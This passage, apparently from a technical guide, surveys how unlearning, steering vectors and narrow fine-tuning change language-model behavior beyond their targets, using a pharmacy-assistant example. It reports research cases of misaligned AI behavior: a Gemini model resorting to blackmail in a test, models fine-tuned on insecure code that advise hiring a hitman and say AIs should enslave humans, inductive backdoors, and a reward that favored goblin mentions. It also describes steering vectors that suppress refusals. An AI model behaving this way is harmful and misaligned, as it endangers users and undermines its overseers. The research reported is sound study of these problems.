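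Unlearning also damages retained examples in language models that answer questions. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and found that unlearning damaged closer examples more.

### Protecting the neighbors

All three groups of researchers propose remedies that depend on someone picking out the neighbors. Dolgova and Stich train a small second model, the teacher, on the retained pictures that most resemble the forget set, then use its guesses as new labels for the forgotten pictures. This brought accuracy on the kept couches to 97.4% and on the deleted ones to 53.4%, both fairly close to retraining. The choice of retained pictures largely determined how much the model forgot. With a teacher trained on randomly chosen pictures, accuracy on the deleted couches dropped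 to 20.0%, far below the target of 47.4%.

Cheng and colleagues first raise the model's error on the forget set while holding its performance steady on distant classes and letting it fall on similar ones. They then repair the similar classes, using only changes that have little effect on the forget set and the distant classes. This left test accuracy at 2.3% on aquarium fish and 78.2% on other fish. When they left out a constraint that keeps individual forgotten pictures from recovering, the figures were 14.3% and 87.0%. When the pictures are this similar, some trade-off between forgetting one class and preserving the others may be unavoidable, and researchers can only choose the balance between them.

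Xu and colleagues train on the closest retained examples more often. In tests on forgetting real, famous people, this raised the score on neighboring facts from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. Before any unlearning, the score was 87.6, so most of the loss remained.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark built from networks of linked facts, gives a more mixed picture. The paper starts with NPO, a standard method related to gradient ascent but gentler, and adds training on up to ten neighboring facts, which act as anchors. With anchors, a Llama model forgot every target fact, even on questions that reached the fact in several steps. Without them, it scored only 0.406 out of 1 for forgetting on those multi-step questions.

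But the anchors didn't reliably protect other knowledge. On facts the model was meant to keep, a Mistral model scored 0.839 with anchors and 0.717 without, whereas the Llama model scored 0.698 with them and 0.938 without. These scores also provide little evidence about the boundary, because the facts to keep were deliberately chosen to be more than three links away from the forgotten one. If the model must forget that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the test may include his birthplace but not the country where he received the award.

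### Why removing the examples can leave the trait

A developer with enough money could try to avoid all this by removing every example of the unwanted behavior from the training data and retraining the model. For concept removal, that should produce the reference model itself.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research post from June 2026, reports that this filtering often works surprisingly badly. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the stage in which a developer trains a model on example replies. The team had reason to think filtering would work, because its companion post, *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, had traced most safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models to the combination of pretraining and SFT.

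The researchers studied three traits. Gemini sometimes doubted that the year was really 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressed distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. They took a Gemini model that had been through pretraining only and trained it on 10,000 prompts from the dataset of an open model, Olmo. With replies written by a finished Gemini model, the new model doubted the date and blackmailed. With the original replies from the Olmo dataset, which other models had written, it mostly didn't. (The distress depended more on the prompts than on who wrote the replies.)

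The researchers then looked for the responsible examples. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two replies mentioned a date. When they replaced Gemini's replies to those prompts with the Olmo dataset's and kept Gemini's replies for the rest, the confusion about dates went away. When they deleted those 734 prompts instead, almost nothing changed. The same happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

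One explanation is that when examples are deleted, the model generalizes from the rest to decide how to respond in those cases. It still learns from more than 9,000 replies by Gemini, including whatever features of them are associated with doubting the date. A replacement reply would instead show the model what to do. Google DeepMind isn't sure whether the model picks up the trait from mild examples that the filter missed or from a broader impression of what kind of assistant writes such replies.

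If mild examples are the cause, the filter missed part of S_full, and a better filter might work. The other explanation would be worse for concept removal, because it would mean that a model can have a trait without being trained on a single example of it. A developer could then match the reference perfectly and still not remove the trait. Either way, the company's engineer should write replies that decline and refer people to a pharmacist, rather than only removing the replies that gave doses.

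### Spreading the forgetting on purpose

Some developers want unlearning to cause a loss on neighboring examples, which has so far counted as damage. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer, for example, propose letting the forgetting of a face spread to similar faces.

With that goal, Cheng and colleagues' result for DELETE, 2.8% accuracy on the other fish, would look like a success. Most developers would also be pleased if unlearning some harmful instructions removed others. Triantafillou and colleagues mention work from 2024 in which unlearning the steps for theft may also have removed the steps for making a bomb, although the forget set contained no examples about bombs.

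With faces, though, forgetting that spreads can harm other people. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a company that controls access by face recognition and has to make its system forget an employee who resigns. If the forgetting spreads to similar faces, the former employee has better privacy, but a colleague who looks like them can't get into the building. No unlearning score can determine whether that trade-off is fair. The developer has to decide before choosing a method, because a method that protects recognition of similar faces will work against the former employee's privacy.

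### From the reference to the retain set

The engineer with the twelve transcripts can now work in a sensible order, starting with the reference. It depends on why the company wants the edit:

| Reason for the edit | Reference | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A customer withdraws consent for training on one chat log | The model trained without that log | Possibly no change at all |
| Some training conversations contain wrong doses, and the company has found a third of them | The model trained without any of them | The errors also stop for drugs that appear only in the conversations it hasn't found |
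| The public shouldn't get doses from the assistant | The scope statement, since no retrained model is known to behave this way | The assistant declines where the statement requires it, and still answers the nurse |

The company's case is the last one. Unlearning may still be a useful part of the edit, but the engineer should judge the result by the scope statement, not by how much the assistant has forgotten.

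The engineer then builds the forget set. Because forgetting can be shallow, the set should contain each kind of answer in several wordings, such as a number of tablets, a weight in milligrams and a bare "yes" to "is two enough?". It should also include the Spanish conversations and anything else the scope statement covers that the twelve transcripts lack. The engineer should keep some wordings out of training to test afterwards whether the edit covers them.

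A model can write the forget set, but it may then also determine how much is unlearned. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Li and Zhang who tested edits to image models) describes MAGE, a system that needs only a name. Given "Taylor Swift", MAGE has the model describe her many times, keeps the details that recur, and uses them to find further associations. The model then writes questions to forget, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and questions about related people it should remember, such as Ed Sheeran.

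This has an advantage, because people who supply their own forget sets can include somebody else's data. But the boundary then depends on what the model happens to mention. In one test with NPO, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on forgotten people and from 0.69 to 0.40 on their neighbors, while accuracy on general trivia fell from 41% to 17%. If the company uses a system like this, a person should read the questions before training starts.

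The retain set should come mostly from near the boundary: nurses asking for doses, members of the public asking about paracetamol or side effects, owners asking about their dogs. The engineer can borrow the weighting from Xu and colleagues, who rank retained examples by closeness to the forget set and draw each one with a probability proportional to

w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank / (α · N))

where N is the number of retained examples, α is the fraction that gets extra weight and β is the size of the boost. With 10,000 examples, α = 0.1 and β = 4, the closest example has a weight of about 5, the 500th has a weight of 3, and everything beyond the 1,000th has a weight of 1. The closest thousand then make up about a quarter of the draws instead of a tenth.

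The engineer can't tell from the ranking which side of the boundary an example is on. A question in Spanish from a member of the public may be just as close to the transcripts as a question from a nurse, but only the first belongs in the forget set. So someone has to label the close examples using the scope statement before the weighting can help.

It's also worth keeping some of the nurses' questions out of the retain set, to test whether the assistant still refuses questions it wasn't trained on. Dolgova and Stich show, for a simplified model trained with random labels on the forget set, that further training on all the retained data can restore correct outputs on those examples and still leave errors on new inputs close to the forgotten ones.

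## How far a steering vector reaches

With a steering vector, the company could edit the model's behavior without changing its weights. The model would still contain the dose information, so the nurse could in principle still get a dose, and an engineer could turn the edit off at any time. But the vector affects how the model processes any input it is applied to, whether or not that input resembles the twelve transcripts. How far the edit reaches depends on the contrast between the examples, how strongly the vector is applied, and which inputs it is applied to.

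### Building the vector

The vector v is the difference of averages from before: the model's average activations at one layer when the twelve transcripts have new replies that decline, minus the average with the original replies. When someone uses the assistant, the engineer's code adds v to the activations h at that layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition builds a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs.

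In this recipe, every question appears on both sides of the subtraction. If we simplify by treating the activations as one part from the question and another from the reply, the question's part cancels, along with all five features that the transcripts share. The remainder is roughly "decline", with nothing about drugs, patients or English, so the vector corresponds to the empty list among the 32 scopes.

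In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built a refusal vector by combining 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful replies. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and one model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

A contrast can also leave in something that nobody wanted. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The letter C always stood for "expected". Tested with the same letters, the vectors raised the log-likelihood of the intended answer, relative to the alternative, by 4.63. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the effect on the intended answer ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, while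 the old letter still gained between 3.00 and 4.13. The vectors had mostly been pushing the models toward a letter, and a test with the original letters would have looked like a success. (On another dataset, of moral judgments, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.)

The company could easily make a similar mistake. If all twelve of the new replies begin with "I'm sorry", the vector will partly encode apologizing.

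### A neighbor in two dimensions

Suppose that activations had only two dimensions. Moving along (1, 0) makes the assistant more inclined to decline dose questions from the public, which is the target. Moving along (0, 1) makes it more inclined to decline dose questions from clinicians, a neighboring behavior that the company wants to keep as it is. The engineer's vector comes out as (0.8, 0.6). At a strength of 5, it shifts the activations by

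5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3)

so the target moves by 4 and the neighbor by 3.

Lowering α shrinks the target's and the neighbor's shifts in the same proportion, but it can still change the edit's scope because a reply changes only once the shift is large enough. Suppose the assistant starts declining the public when the target has moved by 2.5, and starts declining nurses when the neighbor has moved by 2. Any α from 3.125 up to about 3.33 then makes the assistant decline the public but not nurses. An engineer who chose 4 to be safe would make it decline nurses too.

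The engineer could instead remove the neighbor's direction from the vector. If n is the neighbor's direction, with length 1, the new vector is

v − (v · n)n

where v · n measures how much of v lies along n. Here that leaves (0.8, 0), and a strength of 5 moves the target by 4 and the neighbor by 0. This solves the problem completely for clinicians. But a real model has thousands of dimensions, and the subtraction only protects neighbors that someone thought to name. If the vector also has a component that makes the assistant decline questions about pets, and nobody remembered the dog, its owner still gets a refusal.

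Removing the neighbor's direction also weakens the effect on the target when the two directions overlap. If the neighbor's direction were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), removing it would leave (0.224, −0.168), and a strength of 5 would move the target by only 1.12. The directions for declining a member of the public and declining a nurse probably do overlap, because the behaviors are similar.

A safety fix learned from one steering vector may not fully work on another. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes learning, for each vector, the component that weakens a model's safety, and then removing it. Removing the average of the components learned for three other behaviors from a sycophancy vector eliminated only a little over half of the added vulnerability, while removing the component learned for the sycophancy vector itself eliminated all of it.

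Steering is also less precise in real models than the arrows suggest. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, and had another model score the effect on 67 behaviors. Steering toward each behavior caused roughly 22 to 33 side effects. The typical side effect was small, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but the strongest exceeded one point on one model.

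The overlap between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects in these models, although in the two-dimensional picture it determines how much steering one moves the other. Part of the reason is that overlap is symmetric, while side effects often depend on which behavior is steered. On one model, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Later layers also transform the steering before it reaches the output, so an engineer who has removed a neighboring behavior's direction still has to test that behavior. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how steering changes as it passes through those layers. In 68% to 78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a flagged side effect would strengthen or weaken a behavior.

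### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use "specificity" for whether steering changes only what the developer meant to change, and they distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as math.
- Control specificity means that closely related behavior stays the same. For the company, this would include answering nurses.
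- Robust specificity means that the related behavior also stays the same on unusual inputs, such as a nurse's question that follows a long pasted chart.

They tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first is the difference of averages. The second trains a classifier to tell positive from negative examples and uses its weights as the vector. The third, called a supervised steering vector, adjusts the vector until the desired replies become likely. The fourth combines the second and third. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, subtracts a named neighbor's direction, as in the two-dimensional example, then removes the resulting direction from the activations instead of adding it.

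They applied each method to two problems. One was refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the related behavior was refusing requests that really are harmful. The other was ignoring a supplied document that contradicts what the model learned in training. There, the related behavior was answering correctly from memory, first with no document and then with an irrelevant one. The table gives the range of changes across all methods and models, where 0.10 means ten percentage points:

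| What they measured | Steering against needless refusals | Steering toward the document |
|---|---|---|
| Target behavior | +0.04 to +0.32 | +0.08 to +0.27 |
| General knowledge | −0.29 to +0.03 | −0.27 to +0.07 |
| Related behavior, ordinary inputs | −0.10 to +0.05 | −0.07 to +0.05 |
| Related behavior, shifted inputs | Worse for every method on every model | −0.25 to −0.10 |

Only the supervised steering vector caused large losses in general knowledge, and no other method lost more than 0.07. Related behavior got worse in every case on shifted inputs, even though ordinary tests of it had looked reassuring. For the first problem, the shifted inputs were disguised harmful requests, and steered models were more likely to comply with them.

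In the second problem, the difference of averages made Qwen-7B follow a contradicting document 80% of the time instead of 55%. Its accuracy barely changed with no document, from 42% to 40%, but fell from 25% to 4% with an irrelevant one, such as a document that mentions who won a basketball championship in 1996 when the question is about 1994. The engineers wanted the model to use the document when it answers the question, but the vector seems to have brought the model closer to using the document regardless.

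Adding examples of the related behavior didn't fix this. For needless refusals, Goyal and Daumé got about the same results with and without examples of properly refused harmful requests. This is probably because such examples can only change the vector's direction. They can't make it affect some inputs and not others, as a "leave alone" label could in training a classifier. If the company adds nurses' questions with helpful answers to its positive examples, the engineer gets a slightly different v and still adds it to every conversation.

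Choosing α also involved a value judgment. For needless refusals, Goyal and Daumé chose the strength with the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones, which counts both kinds of error equally. Suppose the company's assistant declines 80% of the public's dose questions and 10% of nurses' questions at α = 2, and 95% and 30% at α = 4. The gap is 70 points at α = 2 and 65 at α = 4, so this rule gives α = 2. But if giving a dose to a member of the public is nine times as bad as refusing a nurse, the total harm from 100 questions of each kind is 9 × 20 + 10 = 190 at α = 2 and 9 × 5 + 30 = 75 at α = 4, which makes α = 4 the better choice.

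### From one example to many inputs

In 2025 Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan reduced the number of examples to one. They used gradient descent rather than subtracting averages, adjusting a vector until the model gave a chosen kind of reply to a single prompt. Vectors optimized to suppress refusal on one request also worked on many others. Vectors optimized to make a model write insecure code led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The single example used in each case could hardly have specified how broad the change should be.

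"One example" can be misleading, however, if it counts only successes. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reports that a method related to the steering vector raised the success rate on a robot task from 7% to 60%. The method used one successful attempt and 14 failed ones, and the failed attempts supplied most of the contrast.

More examples mainly make a steering vector more stable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent. That stability doesn't help an engineer decide how broadly the edit should apply.

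The effect of a vector also varies a lot between inputs within its intended scope. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 behaviors on two models. For several behaviors, the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way, which an average over all inputs would hide. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviors on one of the same models. Subtracting one example from the other in each pair gives a set of differences, and their average is the steering vector. Braun found that the vector is more reliable the more these differences point the same way. The engineer can check this for the twelve transcripts before steering anything.

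Even a fixed set of examples doesn't determine a single vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, used two methods to extract vectors from the same 50 pairs. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, in one case more than 120 degrees apart, yet their measured effects were nearly the same. The effects would also match if neither vector did much, which weakens the result. But it's still a reason not to assume that two vectors with the same test score will have the same effect in the case of the dog's owner.

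Language is one of the features the company cares about, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from English examples in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller of the paper's two models, the difference-of-averages vector had almost the same effect on the target in these languages as in English (0.309 and 0.314 on a two-point scale). But it did more damage to the replies, whose relevance to the user's request fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English, and whose fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. A vector built from the English transcripts might therefore stop the assistant from giving doses in Spanish, as the company wants, but also make its Spanish replies less relevant and less fluent.

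Across 23 methods, Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew with strength, and that no form of activation steering beat a well-written prompt on the target without causing more side effects. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested feature steering, which adjusts individual features that a separate network has identified in the activations. Two Llama models answered exam questions in 14 requested styles, such as "humorous" or "educational". Steering produced more of the requested style than putting the same request in the prompt, but it lowered accuracy from 66% to 46% on the smaller model and from 87% to 73% on the larger one.

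These results suggest that a prompt is the obvious first thing to try. The company can paste its whole scope statement into a prompt, including the parts about the nurse and the dog, which it can't do with a vector. But users can try to argue a model out of its instructions, and Lee and colleagues found that prompting 2024 models to stay within one topic usually worked less well than a conditional form of steering.

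### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering uses two vectors. One is the refusal vector, and the other, the condition vector c, detects the inputs that should trigger it. To get c, Lee and colleagues collect prompts that belong to a category and prompts that don't, and find the main direction along which the activations vary. For each new input, they measure how closely its activations line up with c and compare the result with a threshold θ. The rule is then

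h′ = h + f · αv

where f is 1 if the input meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't.

With "harmful" as the condition, one model, Hermes 2 Pro, refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, but only 2.4% of harmless prompts, up from 1.0%. The model's weights and most of its replies to harmless prompts stayed the same.

The condition sets the edit's scope, much like SERAC's scope classifier. For health consultation, one of the categories they tested, Lee and colleagues contrasted 700 health prompts with 3,500 prompts about other things, including legal opinions, hate speech and everyday tasks. A condition like that would presumably count the questions from the nurse, the dog's owner and the person with a headache as health consultations, and the model would refuse them all. To get the scope it wants, the company would have to include those questions among the prompts that shouldn't trigger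 the refusal.

Restricting a model to one category of prompts may not work well when those prompts resemble the others. When Lee and colleagues tried this, it worked better for categories whose prompts differed more in meaning from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. A nurse's question and a patient's question about the same antibiotic can differ by three words, so this method may have trouble separating them.

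The threshold θ also affects how many inputs the condition covers. Lee and colleagues choose it using a score that counts missed refusals and false refusals equally, but the company wouldn't want them weighted equally. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside the category, so one wrong symbol in the code could give the company an assistant that only discusses doses.

A condition can also determine whether α is positive or negative. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), the sign depends on an estimate of whether an argument is logically valid. K-CAST, a different way of checking the condition, worked about as well as the original on a small Qwen model but much better on a small Llama model, where it raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

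*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids an explicit condition for when to steer by turning the steering vector into small changes to selected parts of the model's weights. Each change has more effect on inputs for which that part already contributed to the behavior. At the same performance on other tasks, this improved safety by 17.2% over the best steering method in the comparison. But the model's earlier training then determines which inputs are affected most, and nobody at the company has reviewed that.

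The refusal vector can also affect too much of a single reply. The company wants the assistant to decline to say how much of a drug to take and answer the rest of the message as usual. In Lee and colleagues' method, once an input meets the condition, the vector stays on for the rest of the reply. A patient who asks how much to take and whether the drug causes dizziness may get no answer to either question. The engineer could build the vector from replies that decline to give the amount and then discuss side effects, but one vector may not be able to produce both the refusal and the answer.

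The company can make some of these decisions without looking at activations. It can leave the vector off in the hospital's ward tool, where staff have logged in, and turn it on for the pharmacy chain's website. On the website, the company still needs a condition that distinguishes dosage questions from questions about side effects, and antibiotics from paracetamol.

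## Why fine-tuning on a narrow set changes behavior elsewhere

Targeted fine-tuning could teach the assistant distinctions that a steering vector tends to miss. If the engineer supplements the twelve rewritten replies with examples in which nurses do get their answer, and there are enough examples of both kinds, the model may learn the boundary quite well. But the training changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Most of the damage from unlearning fell on close neighbors of the forget set, such as the other kinds of fish. Fine-tuning can change behavior much further from the training examples. For example, a model trained on computer code can start giving different advice about marriage.

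### Insecure code and bad advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained only code with a security flaw. One such flaw was a function that copies a file and then lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The requests didn't mention security, and the replies didn't mention the flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, doing so on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

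The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet, and that a user fed up with her husband consider hiring a hitman. It also said that AIs should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a more capable model, and was close to zero in weaker ones.

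Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but with users asking for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third is the most informative because the replies in its training data contained the same code. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model generalizes from the apparent intent behind the replies, which is sabotage when a flaw is slipped into a stranger's program and help when a teacher asks for a flawed example.

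This makes it more plausible that a model trained to refer people elsewhere could learn to care more about covering itself, as Anthropic worries. But the experiment used harmful replies, so it can't show how a model would generalize from refusals.

The format of a question also affects how much misalignment appears in testing. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences from a model they had told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers like 666 and 911. The resulting misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code misbehaved more often when they had to format their answers as Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who asks only plain questions could therefore miss the problem.

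A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviors changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is supposed to give bad medical advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good replies, and these models barely became more misaligned. Among the other fine-tuned models, those with nearly the same overall rate could differ a lot in which behaviors had become worse.

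### Old bird names and other harmless data

Some of the same researchers found broad effects from harmless data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

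The bird names fit at least two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone in the 19th century would". A person who saw only the examples would probably pick the first. The model learned something closer to the second, plausibly because old bird names appear mostly in old books, so it already associated them with everything else in those books.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and fits many other people, but the model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer checking the training examples one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

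A model can even learn the opposite of what its examples show. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained one on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film. The model had presumably learned both plots in earlier training and drew on them in a case that the examples didn't cover.

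In the experiment closest to the company's edit, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*) used unlearning to make two small models stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety. The models also refused less in unrelated areas, such as requests involving bias. The effect spread further when the target was safety, and it was stronger in areas that the model's early layers represented similarly to the target. The company wants to add refusals rather than remove them, and adding them may not spread in the same way. But if refusals on different topics depend partly on the same internal features, as the broad effects of refusal vectors also suggest, then training the assistant to decline dose questions could make it decline other requests.

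### Why models don't find the narrow solution

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could fit the training data perfectly by writing insecure code and changing nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models can learn a narrow solution of this kind, but they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment.

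When they compared the two solutions, the general one reached a lower loss on the training data and held up better when they perturbed it. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text used in pretraining. So the inductive bias favors the general solution, even though both are available. An intuitive way to see why is that "give bad advice about medicine" requires the model to give bad advice and also to check whether the question is medical, while "give bad advice" only requires the first. (The real reason may be less tidy.)

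Engineers can't rely on intuition to predict how fine-tuning on a narrow set will change behavior elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

Changing the pace of training doesn't seem enough to avoid the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no convincing run that fit the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is compatible with the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues found, because their penalty changed the training objective rather than the pace.

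Researchers disagree about what the general solution is. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with the same direction in their activations, which suggests one shared representation of misalignment. Others describe the change as the model taking on an evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes both accounts. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more often.

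The medical and financial datasets share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. When Li and colleagues kept the content of three datasets but changed the format from advice to code, or the reverse, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. So a direction that looks like general misalignment may partly depend on the format of the training conversations.

Researchers could also predict which prompts would elicit misbehavior. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts from real users was from the average training prompt in the model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the model's answers became after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern, which the persona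 account does not easily explain.

Distance probably predicts any single answer less well than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and showed the layer that worked best. But the company's engineer could still use the same measurement to rank real customer questions by their distance from the twelve transcripts and check those near the top first.

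### How one correction moves other outputs

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's behavior elsewhere. Its main idea can be shown with a model that has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). Suppose the output at (1, 0) is too low by 1.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The output at (1, 0) depends only on θ₁, so training adds 1 to θ₁ and leaves θ₂ alone. The weights have moved by (1, 0). At another input, (0.6, 0.8), the output therefore changes by

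1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

although nobody wanted it to change. At (0, 1), it doesn't change at all.

A narrow solution exists here too. Moving the weights by (1, −0.75) also corrects the output at (1, 0), and the output at (0.6, 0.8) stays the same because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But gradient descent won't change θ₂, because θ₂ has no effect on the output for the only training example. A penalty on moving the weights wouldn't help either, because it favors the shortest move that fully corrects the output. That move has length 1, compared with 1.25 for the narrow solution, and it changes the output at (0.6, 0.8).

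Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in the output,

spillover = ½ · E[(f_new(x) − f_old(x))²]

where f_old and f_new are the model before and after fine-tuning, and E is the average over a chosen set of other inputs, such as those that the edit should leave alone. If (0.6, 0.8) is the only such input, the spillover is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.

In a model with billions of weights, each fine-tuning example still has a direction in which a small move of the weights changes its output fastest. With few examples and small moves, fine-tuning stays close to the space T of directions that can be built by combining these. The tangent-space overlap γ measures how much any move within T must affect the other inputs:

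γ² = the minimum of E[(∇f(x) · v)²] over all directions v in T of length 1

Here ∇f(x) · v is the rate at which the output at x changes as the weights move along v. In the example, T contains only the line through (1, 0), so γ is 0.6. Awasthi and colleagues then prove that

spillover ≥ c · (γ · r / σ)²

where r is the size of the errors that the fine-tuning corrects, σ is the most that the outputs on the fine-tuning examples respond to a unit move of the weights, and c is a positive constant. In the example, r and σ are both 1, and c = ½ gives exactly 0.18. Whenever γ is above zero, correcting the examples has to change something else, and doubling the correction quadruples the minimum spillover.

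In this model, outputs can change a lot even for inputs far from the training example. The input (6, 8) is much further from (1, 0) than (0.6, 0.8) is, and its output changes by 6. In one of their experiments, spillover also grew as the other inputs moved further away. The result from Li and colleagues is consistent with this because they measured distance by the angle between activations, not by how far apart the inputs were. Measured by angle, (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) are equally far from (1, 0).

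Awasthi and colleagues tested the account on artificial data with a linear model and a small network with one attention layer. They fine-tuned each on 32 examples from one group of inputs and measured the change on another group. When the groups shared none of their six main directions, the average squared change was about 0.003 for the linear model and 0.006 for the network. When they shared all six, it was about 0.16 and 0.15. A penalty on changing the weights made the changes smaller, but a large overlap still produced a large spillover.

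The proof has limits that matter for language models. It assumes squared error, which isn't the loss developers normally use to train them, and it assumes that the weights move only a little. The experiments covered only linear and simple non-linear models.

The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, because γ is a minimum over more directions. If the developer adds a second training example at (0, 1), T becomes the whole plane, which includes the direction (0.8, −0.6). Moving the weights that way has no effect at (0.6, 0.8), so γ drops to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees any spillover. The actual spillover can still be large, since the output at (0.6, 0.8) rises by 1.4 if both training outputs need to rise by 1. The bound therefore fits twelve transcripts better than 6,000 coding tasks, for which it may guarantee very little. And because it covers only the size of a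 change, it can't explain why training on insecure code leads to advice about hitmen rather than, for example, worse poetry.

### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest example from a deployed product is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where the word was concentrated.

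ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

OpenAI trained this personality with a reward meant to favor a nerdy style. When its researchers compared answers to the same problems, they found that in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. OpenAI had not intended this, and it had applied the reward only together with the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand Nerdy responses, they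 might go from 0.3 to 0.9 per thousand elsewhere. Mentions would still be rare there, but the higher rate would apply across the other 97.5% of responses.

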